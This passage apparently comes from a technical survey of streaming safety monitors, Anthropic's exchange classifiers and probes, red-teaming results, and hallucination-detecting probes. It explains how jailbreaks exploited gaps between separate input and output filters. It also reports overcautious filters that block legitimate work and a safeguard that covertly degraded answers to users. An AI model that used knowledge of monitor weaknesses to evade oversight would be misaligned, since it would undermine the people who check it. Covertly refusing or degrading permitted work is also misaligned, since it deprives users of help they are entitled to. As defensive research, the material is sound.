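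They used three measures to compare streaming monitors. For each unsafe response j, let f_j be the number of the sentence at which the monitor first raises an alarm, or infinity if it never does. Detection@k is the share of unsafe responses that the monitor flags within the first k sentences:

$$\text{Detection@}k = \frac{\text{number of unsafe responses with } f_j \le k}{\text{number of unsafe responses}}$$

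The mean first detection sentence is the average of f_j over the unsafe responses that the monitor detects. The streaming false-positive rate is the share of safe responses in which the monitor raises at least one alarm.

Suppose a monitor flags one unsafe response at sentence 1 and another at sentence 4, and misses a third. Detection@2 is then one third, and the mean first detection sentence is 2.5. The mean excludes the missed response, so a monitor can look fast by catching only the obvious cases. The false-positive rate is strict because the monitor has many chances to wrongly flag a long safe response.

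None of these measures depends on where the harm is. Detection@k counts from the beginning of the response, so a monitor that flagged answer A at Calder's name would get a perfect score, even though the address comes in sentence 6. A monitor that waited for the address would score 0 on Detection@2, although it would be more accurate and the buffer would keep the address from the user. High scores are good only if the harm begins early or the opening makes it predictable.

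Averaged over five benchmarks, SentGuard detected 90.5% of unsafe responses within two sentences, with a streaming false-positive rate of 7.41%. The table shows its results on WildGuardTest next to those of the 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3Guard. Qwen3Guard-Gen was designed for complete responses, but here it also had to judge each response sentence by sentence.

| Monitor | Detection@1 | Detection@2 | Detection@6 | Mean first detection sentence | Streaming false-positive rate |
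|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentGuard | 83.5% | 88.7% | 94.4% | 2.58 | 4.49% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 64.1% | 71.5% | 79.6% | 8.25 | 7.93% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 33.8% | 52.8% | 67.3% | 13.18 | 4.00% |

Each monitor ran at a single setting, and their false-positive rates differ. This matters because making any monitor more sensitive raises both its detection rate and its false-positive rate. On WildGuardTest, these differences don't explain SentGuard's lead, because it detected more than Qwen3Guard-Gen with fewer false positives, and far more than Qwen3Guard-Stream with only slightly more false positives.

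The comparison is less clear on other benchmarks. On BeaverTails, an older open-source monitor called WildGuard detected 77.9% of unsafe responses at the first sentence, compared with 76.3% for SentGuard, but it also flagged 23.8% of safe responses, compared with SentGuard's 7.9%. On Safe-RLHF, SentGuard flagged 15.2% of safe responses, while Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash flagged 10.5% but detected far fewer of the unsafe ones. A fair ranking would set every monitor to the same false-positive rate and then compare detection rates.

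SentGuard's advantage is largest on StreamSafe, where it detected 89.8% of unsafe responses within two sentences, while Qwen3Guard-Stream detected 36.9%. The WildGuardTest result is better evidence, because Yu and colleagues built StreamSafe themselves and trained SentGuard on another part of it. SentGuard had therefore learned their definition of unsafe and the style of the responses. The other monitors had not, and three of them flagged more than 45% of the safe responses.

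### Forecasting harm from sampled continuations

Finding the onset of harm in a response takes a lot of computing, and the result depends on the judge. Kavumba and colleagues built StreamGuard to avoid this step. They trained the monitor to predict from the text so far how harmful the finished response is likely to be.

The target for this prediction comes from sampling. Take a request x and the first t tokens of a response, y_{≤t}. Language models write M different continuations, and a safety judge O gives each completed response a score between 0 and 1. The target is the average:

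$$\hat{v}_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} O\big(x,\; y_{\le t} \,\Vert\, \tilde{y}^{(m)}\big)$$

The tilde marks a sampled continuation, and the double bar means it follows the existing text. Kavumba and colleagues sampled four continuations from each of four models in the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, so M was 16. Qwen3Guard judged the completed responses. If it scores 12 of the 16 as 1 and the rest as 0, the target is 0.75. For the last token of the response, no estimate is necessary, and the target is the label of the whole response.

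The StreamGuard paper gives the example of the unfinished sentence "To build a bomb, first you must". It contains no instructions yet, so a monitor trained to find where harmful content begins may label it safe. StreamGuard should give it a high score because most continuations would be dangerous. An opening such as "The" should get a low score, even in a response that later turns harmful, because most of its continuations are harmless.

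Kavumba and colleagues report that the largest StreamGuard averaged an F1 of 81.9 on six benchmarks of model responses. Qwen3Guard-Stream of the same size scored 80.4 in strict mode, and the mid-sized Qwen3Guard-Stream scored 81.0. Qwen3Guard-Gen, which had access to complete responses, scored 83.6.

On the 813 unsafe responses with a marked sentence, StreamGuard raised an alarm by the end of that sentence 92.6% of the time, compared with 89.9% for Qwen3Guard-Stream. StreamGuard missed 4.9% of the responses entirely, and Qwen3Guard-Stream missed 7.9%. An alarm at the first word counts as on time here, so a monitor could score well by flagging everything. Kavumba and colleagues also measured false alarms on XSTest-Resp, a benchmark whose harmless responses share many words with dangerous ones. StreamGuard flagged 4.5% of these and Qwen3Guard-Stream 4.6%, so the earlier alarms did not come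 from flagging everything.

The method's targets are attached to stretches of text rather than to particular tokens, as onset labels are, so they can be reused for models that split text into different tokens. Kavumba and colleagues reused theirs to train monitors from Google's Gemma family, the better of which reached an F1 of 81.3 with only a billion parameters. The method still needs a judge to label the completed responses, and StreamGuard can learn that judge's mistakes.

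A forecast is an especially poor guide to which words to delete, because it is meant to rise before the harm appears. Deleting the high-scoring words "To build a bomb, first you must" and letting the model continue could still leave the instructions that follow in the response. The table applies the four kinds of training target to answer A.

| Monitor | Sentences 1 to 5 | Sentence 6 (the address) | Sentences 7 to 10 |
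|---|---|---|---|
| SCM | Harmless | Nouns, verbs and adjectives harmful | Harmless |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | Safe | Unsafe from the onset | Unsafe |
| SentGuard | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| StreamGuard | Share of continuations that turn out harmful | High once the address is out | High |

Only SCM's labels return to harmless after sentence 6, so they are the only ones meant to mark where the harm ends. The other monitors treat the whole response as unsafe because of the address, whatever the last four sentences contain. A system would need another tool to remove the address and still deliver the seed-saving advice.

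### Stopping early or waiting for context

Kavumba and colleagues measured the tradeoff between stopping early and waiting for context by changing how they combined the scores of the sampled continuations. They trained one version on the highest score instead of the average, so a single harmful continuation was enough to produce a high target. They trained another on the lowest score, which is high only if every continuation is harmful.

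| Target | Alarm by the end of the marked sentence | Unsafe responses missed | Harmless responses flagged (XSTest-Resp) | Average F1 on responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 95.1% | 3.8% | 6.8% | 79.0 |
| Average score | 92.6% | 4.9% | 4.5% | 81.9 |
| Lowest score | 82.5% | 8.6% | 4.1% | 80.9 |

Using the highest score instead of the average catches a few more unsafe responses in time, but flags 50% more harmless ones. Using the lowest score prevents very few false alarms and makes the monitor much slower. The average looks like the best compromise for general use, though a service that handles very dangerous subjects might accept the extra false alarms that come with the highest score. SCM's k involves a similar trade-off, since a higher count means fewer mistaken stops but more harmful text on the screen.

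Another possibility is to keep the fast monitor and check its alarms. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "how to overdose", which a monitor may block at the word "overdose" even if the text is about preventing an overdose. In this system, an alarm starts a second check, in which a model as small as the monitor predicts in outline how the response will continue and reasons about the whole. The system stops the response only if this model also judges it unsafe.

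Wang and colleagues tested this on four sets of harmless but sensitive requests, with GPT-4o writing the answers. The second check cut the over-refusal rate from 28.7% to 7.2%. It barely increased harmful answers. Attempts to trick the model into producing them succeeded 12.5% of the time with the check and 12.0% without. When DeepSeek-R1 wrote the answers, over-refusal fell from 20.9% to 9.4%. So most of the false alarms came from a lack of context, which a small model could largely supply by guessing how the answer would continue.

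The second check takes time, however, because the model running it may write up to 1,024 tokens before it reaches a verdict. The main model keeps writing in the meantime. The service can hold that text back, which makes users with harmless questions wait, or show it immediately and risk a user reading the answer to a harmful question before the check finishes.

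## Judging each part in the light of the whole exchange

Lack of context caused most of the false alarms that Wang and colleagues corrected with a second check, and it can also make a filter miss real harm. Harmful content can be spread across several parts that each look harmless alone, like the three facts that reveal Ruth Calder's home in answer B. Anthropic found this problem in the filters that guard Claude, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company redesigned them.

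### Why Anthropic replaced two classifiers with one

Constitutional Classifiers are filters against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Anthropic trains them on synthetic conversations based on a "constitution", a written set of rules about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This document is separate from Claude's Constitution. The filters are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on most of the dangerous questions in a field.

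In the original system, which Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic described in 2025, an input classifier read the user's request and an output classifier read the answer as it streamed. The output classifier had no access to the request, so it could pass an answer that was dangerous only when combined with the request. The input classifier could pass a request whose purpose became clear only once the model began to answer. Further testing at Anthropic found attacks that exploited both gaps.

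An exchange classifier judges the output together with the input. Anthropic's version first checks the request alone. Then, as the model writes its answer, the classifier checks each new batch of tokens together with the request and everything written so far, so it can stop an answer midway. The monitors in the previous section also read the request, but Cunningham and colleagues compared the exchange classifier directly with a design whose output filter doesn't read the request.

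The existing input classifier, a version of the small model Claude Haiku 3.5, worked well when it read the answers too, so there was no need to train a new one. But the old output classifier was a smaller model, so the new system cost 50% more to run than the old pair.

### A probe trained on whole exchanges

Cunningham and colleagues reduced the computation needed by using a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activations. Claude computes these activations anyway while it writes, so the probe adds very little work. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, they estimate that a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

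At token t, the probe multiplies the activations ψ_t by learned weights W and adds a constant b:

$$z_t = W^\top \psi_t + b, \qquad p_t = \sigma(z_t)$$

The result z_t is called a logit. The function σ turns it into a score between 0 and 1, so that a logit of −4 becomes 0.02, 0 becomes 0.5 and 4 becomes 0.98.

Each exchange used to train Anthropic's probe has a single label, harmful or harmless, for the whole conversation. SCM's training data had a label for every token, and probes for hallucinations usually learn from marked spans. Anthropic's probe must learn from that single label to score an answer at every point, so Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to the usual training method to help it.

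The first change was to average the logits over the latest 16 tokens:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}$$

Suppose one token has a logit of 12 and the fifteen before it each have a logit of −4. By itself, the token would score almost 1 and could stop the answer. The average of all sixteen logits is −3, which gives a score of about 0.05. In deployment, Anthropic uses a running average that gives the newest tokens the most weight, because this average requires storing only one number.

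Averaging also makes short passages harder to detect. The address in answer A takes up about 8 tokens. If those had logits of 4 and the 8 tokens before them had logits of −4, the average would be 0 and the score only 0.5. The method therefore suits weapons instructions, which tend to run for many sentences, better than addresses.

The second change was to the loss. Ordinary training computes a loss ℓ at every token by comparing the score with the label y, and gives all tokens equal weight. The new loss gives more weight to tokens with high scores:

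$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t w_t\,\ell\big(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

For a harmful exchange, ℓ is the negative logarithm of the score, and for a harmless one it is the negative logarithm of 1 minus the score. The weights w_t add up to 1, and τ controls how much of the weight goes to the highest scores. Cunningham and colleagues set τ to 1.

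### Two exchanges with the same opening

Cunningham and colleagues justify the weighting with two exchanges, A and B (not the two answers about Ruth Calder), that begin with the same harmless text. A then turns harmful and has the label 1, while B stays harmless and has the label 0.

The probe receives identical text during the opening, so it must give both exchanges the same score s there. With ordinary training, the loss at each token of the opening, added up over the two exchanges, is

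$$-\log s - \log(1-s)$$

The combined loss is smallest at s = 0.5. A score below 0.5 reduces the loss for B but raises it by more for A, so training pushes the score of a harmless passage towards 0.5.

To see what the weighting changes, suppose the opening makes up half of each exchange and the probe already scores the second half correctly, at 0.98 in A and 0.02 in B. The table compares two possible scores for the opening, leaving out the blurring where the halves meet.

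| | Opening scored 0.5 | Opening scored 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss, exchange A | 0.36 | 2.02 |
| Ordinary loss, exchange B | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| **Ordinary loss, total** | **0.71** | **2.04** |
| Weighted loss, exchange A | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Weighted loss, exchange B | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| **Weighted loss, total** | **0.71** | **0.04** |

Ordinary training pushes the score towards 0.5 because it heavily penalises a score of 0.02 on every opening token of A. With the weighted loss, those tokens have a logit of −4 while the harmful ones have 4, so the opening gets only about 0.03% of the weight in A, and correctly scoring it as harmless adds almost nothing to the loss. In B, a score of 0.5 would be the highest in the exchange and get nearly all the weight. The weighted loss therefore penalises false alarms heavily, which makes sense for a filter that can end an answer with a single alarm.

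StreamGuard's score is a forecast, so it should be about 0.5 for this opening if half of the opening's continuations are harmful. The score from Anthropic's probe, by contrast, is supposed to stay low until the exchange has become harmful.

Like Qwen3Guard-Stream, the probe doesn't learn where the harm ends, because every token of a harmful exchange is labeled 1. A rising score indicates that the exchange as a whole has become harmful by that point, and the cause may be many sentences earlier.

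Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract weapons information. Each change reduced the share of successful attacks, and using both reduced it most. The best probe read every layer of the model and let about 1.4% of attacks through, nearly matching a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. But it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The test counted an attack as stopped if the probe flagged it at any point in the answer, which the researchers acknowledge may make the probe look better than it is.

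### Escalating to a larger classifier

In the final system, the probe monitors every exchange. If its score passes a threshold, the system doesn't refuse but sends the exchange to the classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. It then combines the two logits:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

For example, a probe logit of 2 and a classifier logit of −4 give a combined score of −0.7, so the larger classifier can override a moderate alarm from the probe. Escalating also allows a low threshold for the probe, since a false alarm at this stage uses some computing but doesn't cause a refusal. Combining the scores helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. Their scores agreed less closely than the scores of two separate classifiers.

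Anthropic tested this system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, in a "shadow" deployment that did not affect users. The probe sent about 5.5% of queries to the larger classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05%, which would have been refused in normal use. An earlier two-stage design used a small language model instead of the probe for the first check, and that model accounted for about 77% of the running cost.

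### How well the four systems held up

Red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, tried to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the system to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

| System | Vulnerabilities | Red-teaming queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Refusals on production traffic | Relative cost |
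|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.01871 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage system without a probe | 5 | 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The exchange classifier cut the vulnerability rate by about half, but the counts are small. If it were no more robust than the old pair and every query had the same chance of success, a result at least this good would still occur about a quarter of the time. For the final system, the chance is about 15%. The attack times are further evidence for reading the whole exchange. Red-teamers found four attacks on the old pair that worked on all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours. They found only one against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours.

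Context may not explain the whole improvement. The exchange classifier also used a larger model to read the answers, and it guarded Claude Opus 4, while the old pair guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7. Cunningham and colleagues think the difference in guarded models matters little, because earlier work found that robustness depended mainly on the classifiers. Comparing two classifiers of the same size, one given the request and one not, would have isolated the effect of context.

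The tests with paid red-teamers may also miss attacks that more skilled people would find. In that program, no single attack on the two-stage system without a probe got detailed enough answers to all eight questions. But experts outside the program later found universal jailbreaks for that system, using automated tools and considerable effort. About 1,700 hours of red-teaming on the final system produced no universal jailbreaks.

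There are two refusal rates for the old design. Sharma and colleagues reported in 2025 that the original system refused 0.38% of production traffic, while the 0.073% in the table is for the version that Cunningham and colleagues built for their comparison. The final system's rate of 0.050% is a sevenfold reduction from 0.38%, but only about a third lower than 0.073%. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two systems before it, so its main advantage over them is its lower computing cost. None of these percentages is a false-positive rate, since some of the refused requests were presumably dangerous.

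### What users see in late 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI now handle an alarm differently depending on the product. The table draws on Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, and on OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* and its developer guide to safety checks. An API is the interface developers use to build a model into their own software.

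| Product | What happens when a classifier fires |
|---|---|
| Claude apps, default setting | A notice appears, and a less capable Claude model answers under its own name. |
| Claude apps, switching turned off | The conversation pauses. The user can edit the message or send it to another model. |
| Claude API, no second model set up | The developer receives a refusal signal, usually with a policy category, and should discard any partial answer. |
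| Claude API, streaming, second model set up | The second model continues from the partial answer. |
| Claude API, not streaming, second model set up | The partial answer disappears, and the second model starts afresh. |
| ChatGPT and Codex | The answer may take longer. It then continues, or the content is not shown. |
| OpenAI API | OpenAI may hold back the stream during a check. If the check fails, no text appears. |

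Anthropic passes some requests to a less capable model, which it calls fallback, because that model can give less help to someone who means harm. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, flagged biology requests to Claude Fable 5 go to Claude Opus 5, and requests about attacking computer systems go to the older Opus 4.8. On Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, Anthropic blocks attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning instead of passing them to another model.

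These safeguards still catch a lot of legitimate work. Anthropic describes the ones on Fable 5 as "intentionally broad" and does not recommend the model for professional biology research. Users who set off the filters on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model in the December trial, received an error message and could rephrase or continue with the older Sonnet 4. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters* warns that even git commit hashes, which identify saved versions of a program, could set off the filters.

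Checking a wide context also creates false alarms. The checks on Opus 5 cover the files, web search results and stored memories that the model uses, so Anthropic warns that text the user never typed can trigger a switch to a less capable model. The conversation then stays with that model until the user changes it back. Even then, the same classifier may flag the conversation again because the flagged request is still in it, so Anthropic tells developers to remove or rephrase that turn, or clear the conversation, before they continue.

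Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June with a safeguard that weakened its answers to some requests about building advanced AI models, and did not tell users when this happened. Anthropic disclosed the safeguard only in one paragraph of a 319-page document. After researchers and developers protested, Anthropic apologised and announced that it would visibly send such requests to Opus 4.8, in a statement quoted by the blogger Simon Willison.

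OpenAI's public pages describe the result of a check as all or nothing. If ChatGPT can't show the content, OpenAI suggests retrying with a narrower request that leaves out procedural details, so the user has to guess which part caused the problem. In the OpenAI forum thread *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a user describes asking the coding tool Codex to show whatever part of a blocked biology answer was allowed, and getting the same warning again. This is one person's account, but it fits the help page, which mentions no way to receive the permitted part.

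According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI also added classifiers that read the model's internal activations for GPT-5.6, then improved how its safeguards handle context across conversations for GPT-6 Astra. A separate monitor watches for unauthorised actions by the model itself. When it pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action before the work continues, which is more targeted than ending the task.

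Separate classifiers matter because the model's own refusals can fail. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that an early version of the model with the biological classifiers switched off rarely refused a set of dangerous requests. Every version with the full safeguards refused them throughout the testing, and OpenAI later supplied a version that refused them even without the classifiers.

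### Wide context, narrow action

The Anthropic experiments are good evidence for reading the whole exchange before judging any part of it, but they don't show that a system must withhold the whole answer. Cunningham and colleagues compared only systems that refused or stopped the answer after an alarm, and none that removed part of it and delivered the rest.

Streaming fallback already separates these two decisions. The classifier reads the whole exchange, but the user keeps the text that has arrived and another model writes the rest. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, likewise lets developers choose whether the second model starts again or continues from the interruption. This method is still crude, because any harmful text already shown stays on the screen and the second model has to continue or abandon the first answer's unfinished plan.

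In answer B, removing one of the three facts is enough, so the action could be much narrower. A system could delete each of the ten sentences in turn and have the exchange classifier judge the request with the remaining nine. An accurate classifier would reject the seven versions that still contain all three facts and accept the three that lack sentence 3, 6 or 9. The system should then delete sentence 3 or 9, because deleting sentence 6 would leave the fewest homes that fit the remaining facts.

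This search tests each edit by judging the whole exchange again, so nobody has to pick out one sentence as the harmful one. If the system must delete more than one sentence, it has many more versions to check, since ten sentences form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950. The classifier may also misjudge edited answers because they differ from the conversations in its training data, and each additional version gives it another chance to pass a harmful answer by mistake.

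A stronger objection is that some people are deliberately seeking the harmful information. A partial answer gives them most of what they asked for, and a visible gap shows them what to look for elsewhere. The classifier can't account for what they find in another conversation or on another service. Withholding the whole answer is reasonable for weapons instructions, because one leftover piece could contribute to a catastrophe and the final system refuses only about one query in 2,000. It is much harder to justify when someone asks about a seed swap and the answer happens to reveal where the organiser lives.

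## Finding the false statement in a long answer

A false statement is usually easier to isolate than a dangerous one. Suppose Ruth Calder started the Aldermere seed swap in 2014, but the second sentence of answer A gives 2016. A newspaper report of the 2014 swap would prove the error regardless of the other nine sentences, and correcting the year would leave them as useful as before. In answer B, by contrast, the harm came from three sentences together. The user who asked about a seed swap also has no use for the wrong year, whereas someone who wants weapons instructions may try to reconstruct what a filter removed.

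Flagging or repairing only the offending part of an answer looks promising for hallucinations, which are statements that are false or that the source material doesn't support. But hallucinations are hard to find quickly, because existing fact-checking tools split an answer into claims and search for evidence on each, and a single sentence can contain tens of claims. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) instead trained probes to detect false details from the model's internal activations as it generates the answer.

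### Labelling names and dates against the web

Training the probes required answers in which every false detail was marked. Obeso and colleagues focused on entities such as people, places, dates, quantities and citations. An entity has a clear start and end, and a false claim usually contains at least one wrong entity.

The researchers started with LongFact, an existing set of 2,280 factual prompts, and wrote about ten times as many new ones on specialised topics, famous people, research literature and court cases. The prompts asked for as many specific details as possible, which encouraged the models to make things up. Claude 4 Sonnet then extracted each entity from the answers, searched the web and labelled it "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". An entity had to be right in its context, so a real scientist credited with someone else's discovery would fail. They counted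 the last two labels as hallucinations, so a true but obscure detail could be marked as false.

Two checks tested the accuracy of Claude's labels. In the first, a person independently researched 50 of the entities and agreed with Claude on 84%. In the second, a language model inserted 904 errors into 100 texts based on Wikipedia. Claude caught 729 of them (81%) and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. It correctly labelled every inserted error it picked out, so all 175 misses were in passages it never picked out. Errors that arise naturally may be harder to catch than inserted ones.

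### Learning from the most suspicious token

The probe computes a score between 0 and 1 for each token, using the same kind of formula as Anthropic's safety probe. The researchers trained it on labels for whole entities, which often cover more than the mistake. In their example, "born in 2002", perhaps only the final token, "02", is wrong, and the model hasn't produced the year yet when it writes "born".

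The loss therefore has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\omega)\sum_{i \in T} w_i\,\mathrm{BCE}(y_i, p_i) \;+\; \omega \sum_{s \in S} \mathrm{BCE}\big(y_s, \max_{i \in s} p_i\big)$$

Here p_i is the score of token i, T is the set of all tokens and S is the set of labelled spans. The label y is 1 for a hallucination and 0 otherwise. BCE is binary cross-entropy, the same loss as ℓ in the formula for Anthropic's probe. The first sum compares every token's score with its label and gives tokens inside labelled spans a weight w_i of 10, because they are much rarer than other tokens. The second sum, the span-max loss, uses only the highest score in each span.

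Suppose "born in 2002" is false and consists of the tokens "born", "in", "20" and "02". The table compares two sets of scores a probe might give these tokens, leaving out the weight of 10.

| Scores for the four tokens | Loss summed over tokens | Span-max loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 | 1.43 | 0.36 |
| 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.95 | 9.04 | 0.05 |

The token-by-token loss favours a probe that gives a moderately high score to every word, including "born", which appears in many true sentences, while the span-max loss favours one that gives a high score only to "02". If the date is true, the span-max loss is small only when all four scores are low.

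Obeso and colleagues raised ω from 0 to 1 during training, so the token-by-token loss gives the probe plenty of guidance at the start and the span-max loss sharpens its focus later. By the end, only the highest score in each span matters, so the probe is no longer trained to mark where a false passage begins or ends. That works for drawing a reader's attention to a date, but a program that deleted only the high-scoring tokens could turn "born in 2002" into "born in 20".

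### How many false details the probes caught

The main tests used Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, with about 25,000 training answers. The researchers compared an ordinary linear probe with a LoRA probe, which also adds small trainable components to the model's layers. They also tested simpler measures of uncertainty. Perplexity is high when the model gave its own words a low probability. Semantic entropy is high when the model's ten continuations of the same text differ in meaning.

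The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 70B. The first number in each cell is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen false entity scores higher than a randomly chosen true one (random guessing gives 0.5). The second is the recall when the detector wrongly flags 10% of the true entities.

| Test | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long answers) | 0.71 / 30% | 0.71 / 39% | 0.87 / 65% | 0.90 / 72% |
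| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.64 / 24% | 0.60 / 26% | 0.87 / 65% | 0.91 / 71% |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.81 / 50% | 0.81 / 55% | 0.95 / 86% | 0.98 / 95% |
| MATH (worked solutions) | 0.78 / 43% | 0.79 / 40% | 0.86 / 69% | 0.88 / 65% |

The medical result is especially encouraging because the training data contained no HealthBench answers. The TriviaQA scores are less impressive than they look, since the researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly in all five attempts or in none. On MATH, they scored each solution by its most suspicious token and checked only whether the final answer was right. The test showed that the probe could often detect a wrong solution, but not whether it had located the mistake.

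A recall of 72% still leaves many errors. If an answer contains 100 entities and 20 are false, the LoRA probe would catch about 14 of them and wrongly flag 8 true ones. If only 5 are false, it would catch 3 or 4 and wrongly flag 9 or 10, so most of its flags would be wrong. These estimates leave out false alarms on other words, because in long answers the researchers scored only the entities that Claude had already picked out. The test measures how well a probe ranks known spans, which is easier than finding them in unmarked text.

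LoRA also changes the model that writes the answers. Without a safeguard, it lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 70.9% to 63.4%. Penalising departures from the original model's predictions raised the score to 71.2% and reduced the AUC only from 0.894 to 0.890. Asking the model whether a sentence contained a hallucination worked poorly on long answers, with AUCs between 0.58 and 0.68.

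Probes also worked on text from models they weren't trained on. Obeso and colleagues trained LoRA probes on five models (the two Llamas, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral Small 24B) and ran each probe on the other models' answers. The AUC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of the probe's AUC on its own model. A company could therefore check a closed model's answers by running them through an open one, at additional cost. Probes trained only on short trivia answers had an AUC about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones.

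### Withholding an answer when the score is high

Obeso and colleagues also used the probe to decide whether the model should answer at all. They tested this on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. As soon as any token's score passed a threshold, the system stopped and replaced the answer with a statement such as "I don't know". With a threshold of 0.5, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 27.9% to 50.4%, but the share it answered fell from 76.1% to 19.1%.

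| Per 100 questions | Without the probe | With the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 21 | 10 |
| Wrong answers | 55 | 9 |
| No answer | 24 | 81 |

The probe removed more than four-fifths of the wrong answers and more than half of the correct ones. That may be a worthwhile tradeoff in medicine, where a wrong answer can do serious damage, but the researchers consider it impractical for general use. Although the probe could locate individual suspicious tokens, the experiment withheld the whole answer if the probe flagged even one. This hardly matters for short questions, because the answer is often a single fact. In a long answer, the same rule would discard many true statements along with each doubtful one.

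### Mistakes in reasoning

A web search can confirm a birth date but rarely helps with a faulty step in a new calculation. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2026) presents TokenHD, a detector for such mistakes. TokenHD is a separate small language model that scores each token of a finished solution, so it doesn't need access to the activations of the model that wrote the solution.

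Four language models produced the labels by marking the faulty passages in GPT-4o-mini's solutions to mathematics problems. They often paraphrased instead of copying, so only 64% of the passages they returned matched the original text. One of the four, OpenAI's o4-mini, then searched the solutions for the intended wording, which raised the share to 98%. Min and colleagues combined the marks in a weighted average, choosing the weights to match labels from stronger, more expensive models on a small sample. o4-mini received about 60% of the weight. This process produced about 49,000 training solutions.

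GPT-5 and o3 marked the errors in the test solutions. The table gives the token F1 on solutions that contained errors.

| Detector | Math-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| TokenHD, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| TokenHD, 8 billion parameters | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
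| o4-mini | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.70 |

The smallest TokenHD model beat GPT-4.1, which had helped label its training data, and it doesn't need to write an analysis before scoring the text. The 8-billion-parameter version correctly left 96% to 99% of tokens unmarked in error-free solutions. In an error-free solution of 500 tokens, it would wrongly mark 6 to 21 tokens on average.

These F1 scores measure agreement with the combined labels of GPT-5 and o3, which did not fully agree with each other. GPT-5 scored between 0.84 and 0.88 against those labels, although it had helped create them. Human raters, assisted by Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave the mathematics and science labels an average of 4.63 out of 5, so the labels are probably sound overall. But o4-mini, o3 and GPT-5 all come from OpenAI, and similarities in how they mark errors may have raised the scores of o4-mini and of the detectors that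 learned mostly from it.

TokenHD also worked on science and finance questions, but programming was harder. The version trained only on mathematics scored 0.49 and 0.41 on two sets of programming problems. Adding programming examples to the training data raised the scores to 0.74 and 0.70. Adding solutions by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash helped much less, raising TokenHD's score on that model's Math-500 solutions only from 0.41 to 0.42. A detector that finds one model's mistakes may therefore work less well on another's, although Obeso and colleagues found good transfer for names and dates.

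### Where does a hallucination begin and end?

People also disagree about which words are false. Vazquez, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *SemEval-2025 Task 3*, describe Mu-SHROOM, a competition to mark the hallucinated spans in language models' answers in 14 languages. It drew 2,618 submissions from 43 teams, and the organisers list high disagreement between annotators as one of the main difficulties.

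Annotators who agree that a statement is false may still mark different parts of it. If "Calder started it in 2016" gives the wrong year, one annotator might mark "2016", another "in 2016" and a third "started it in 2016". *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) explains that the task's organisers handled this with two sets of labels. Hard labels covered text that more than half of the annotators had marked, while soft labels covered any text that at least one had marked.

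For hard labels, the organisers used intersection over union (IoU), the number of characters that both the system and the annotators marked, divided by the number that either marked. For soft labels, they used Spearman correlation, which compares rankings. A system scores well on it if it is most confident about the text that most annotators marked. In the example, the hard label is "in 2016", so a system that marked only the year would have an IoU of 4/7, or 0.57, even though it had found the error exactly. It would do better on the soft labels, because all three annotators marked the year.

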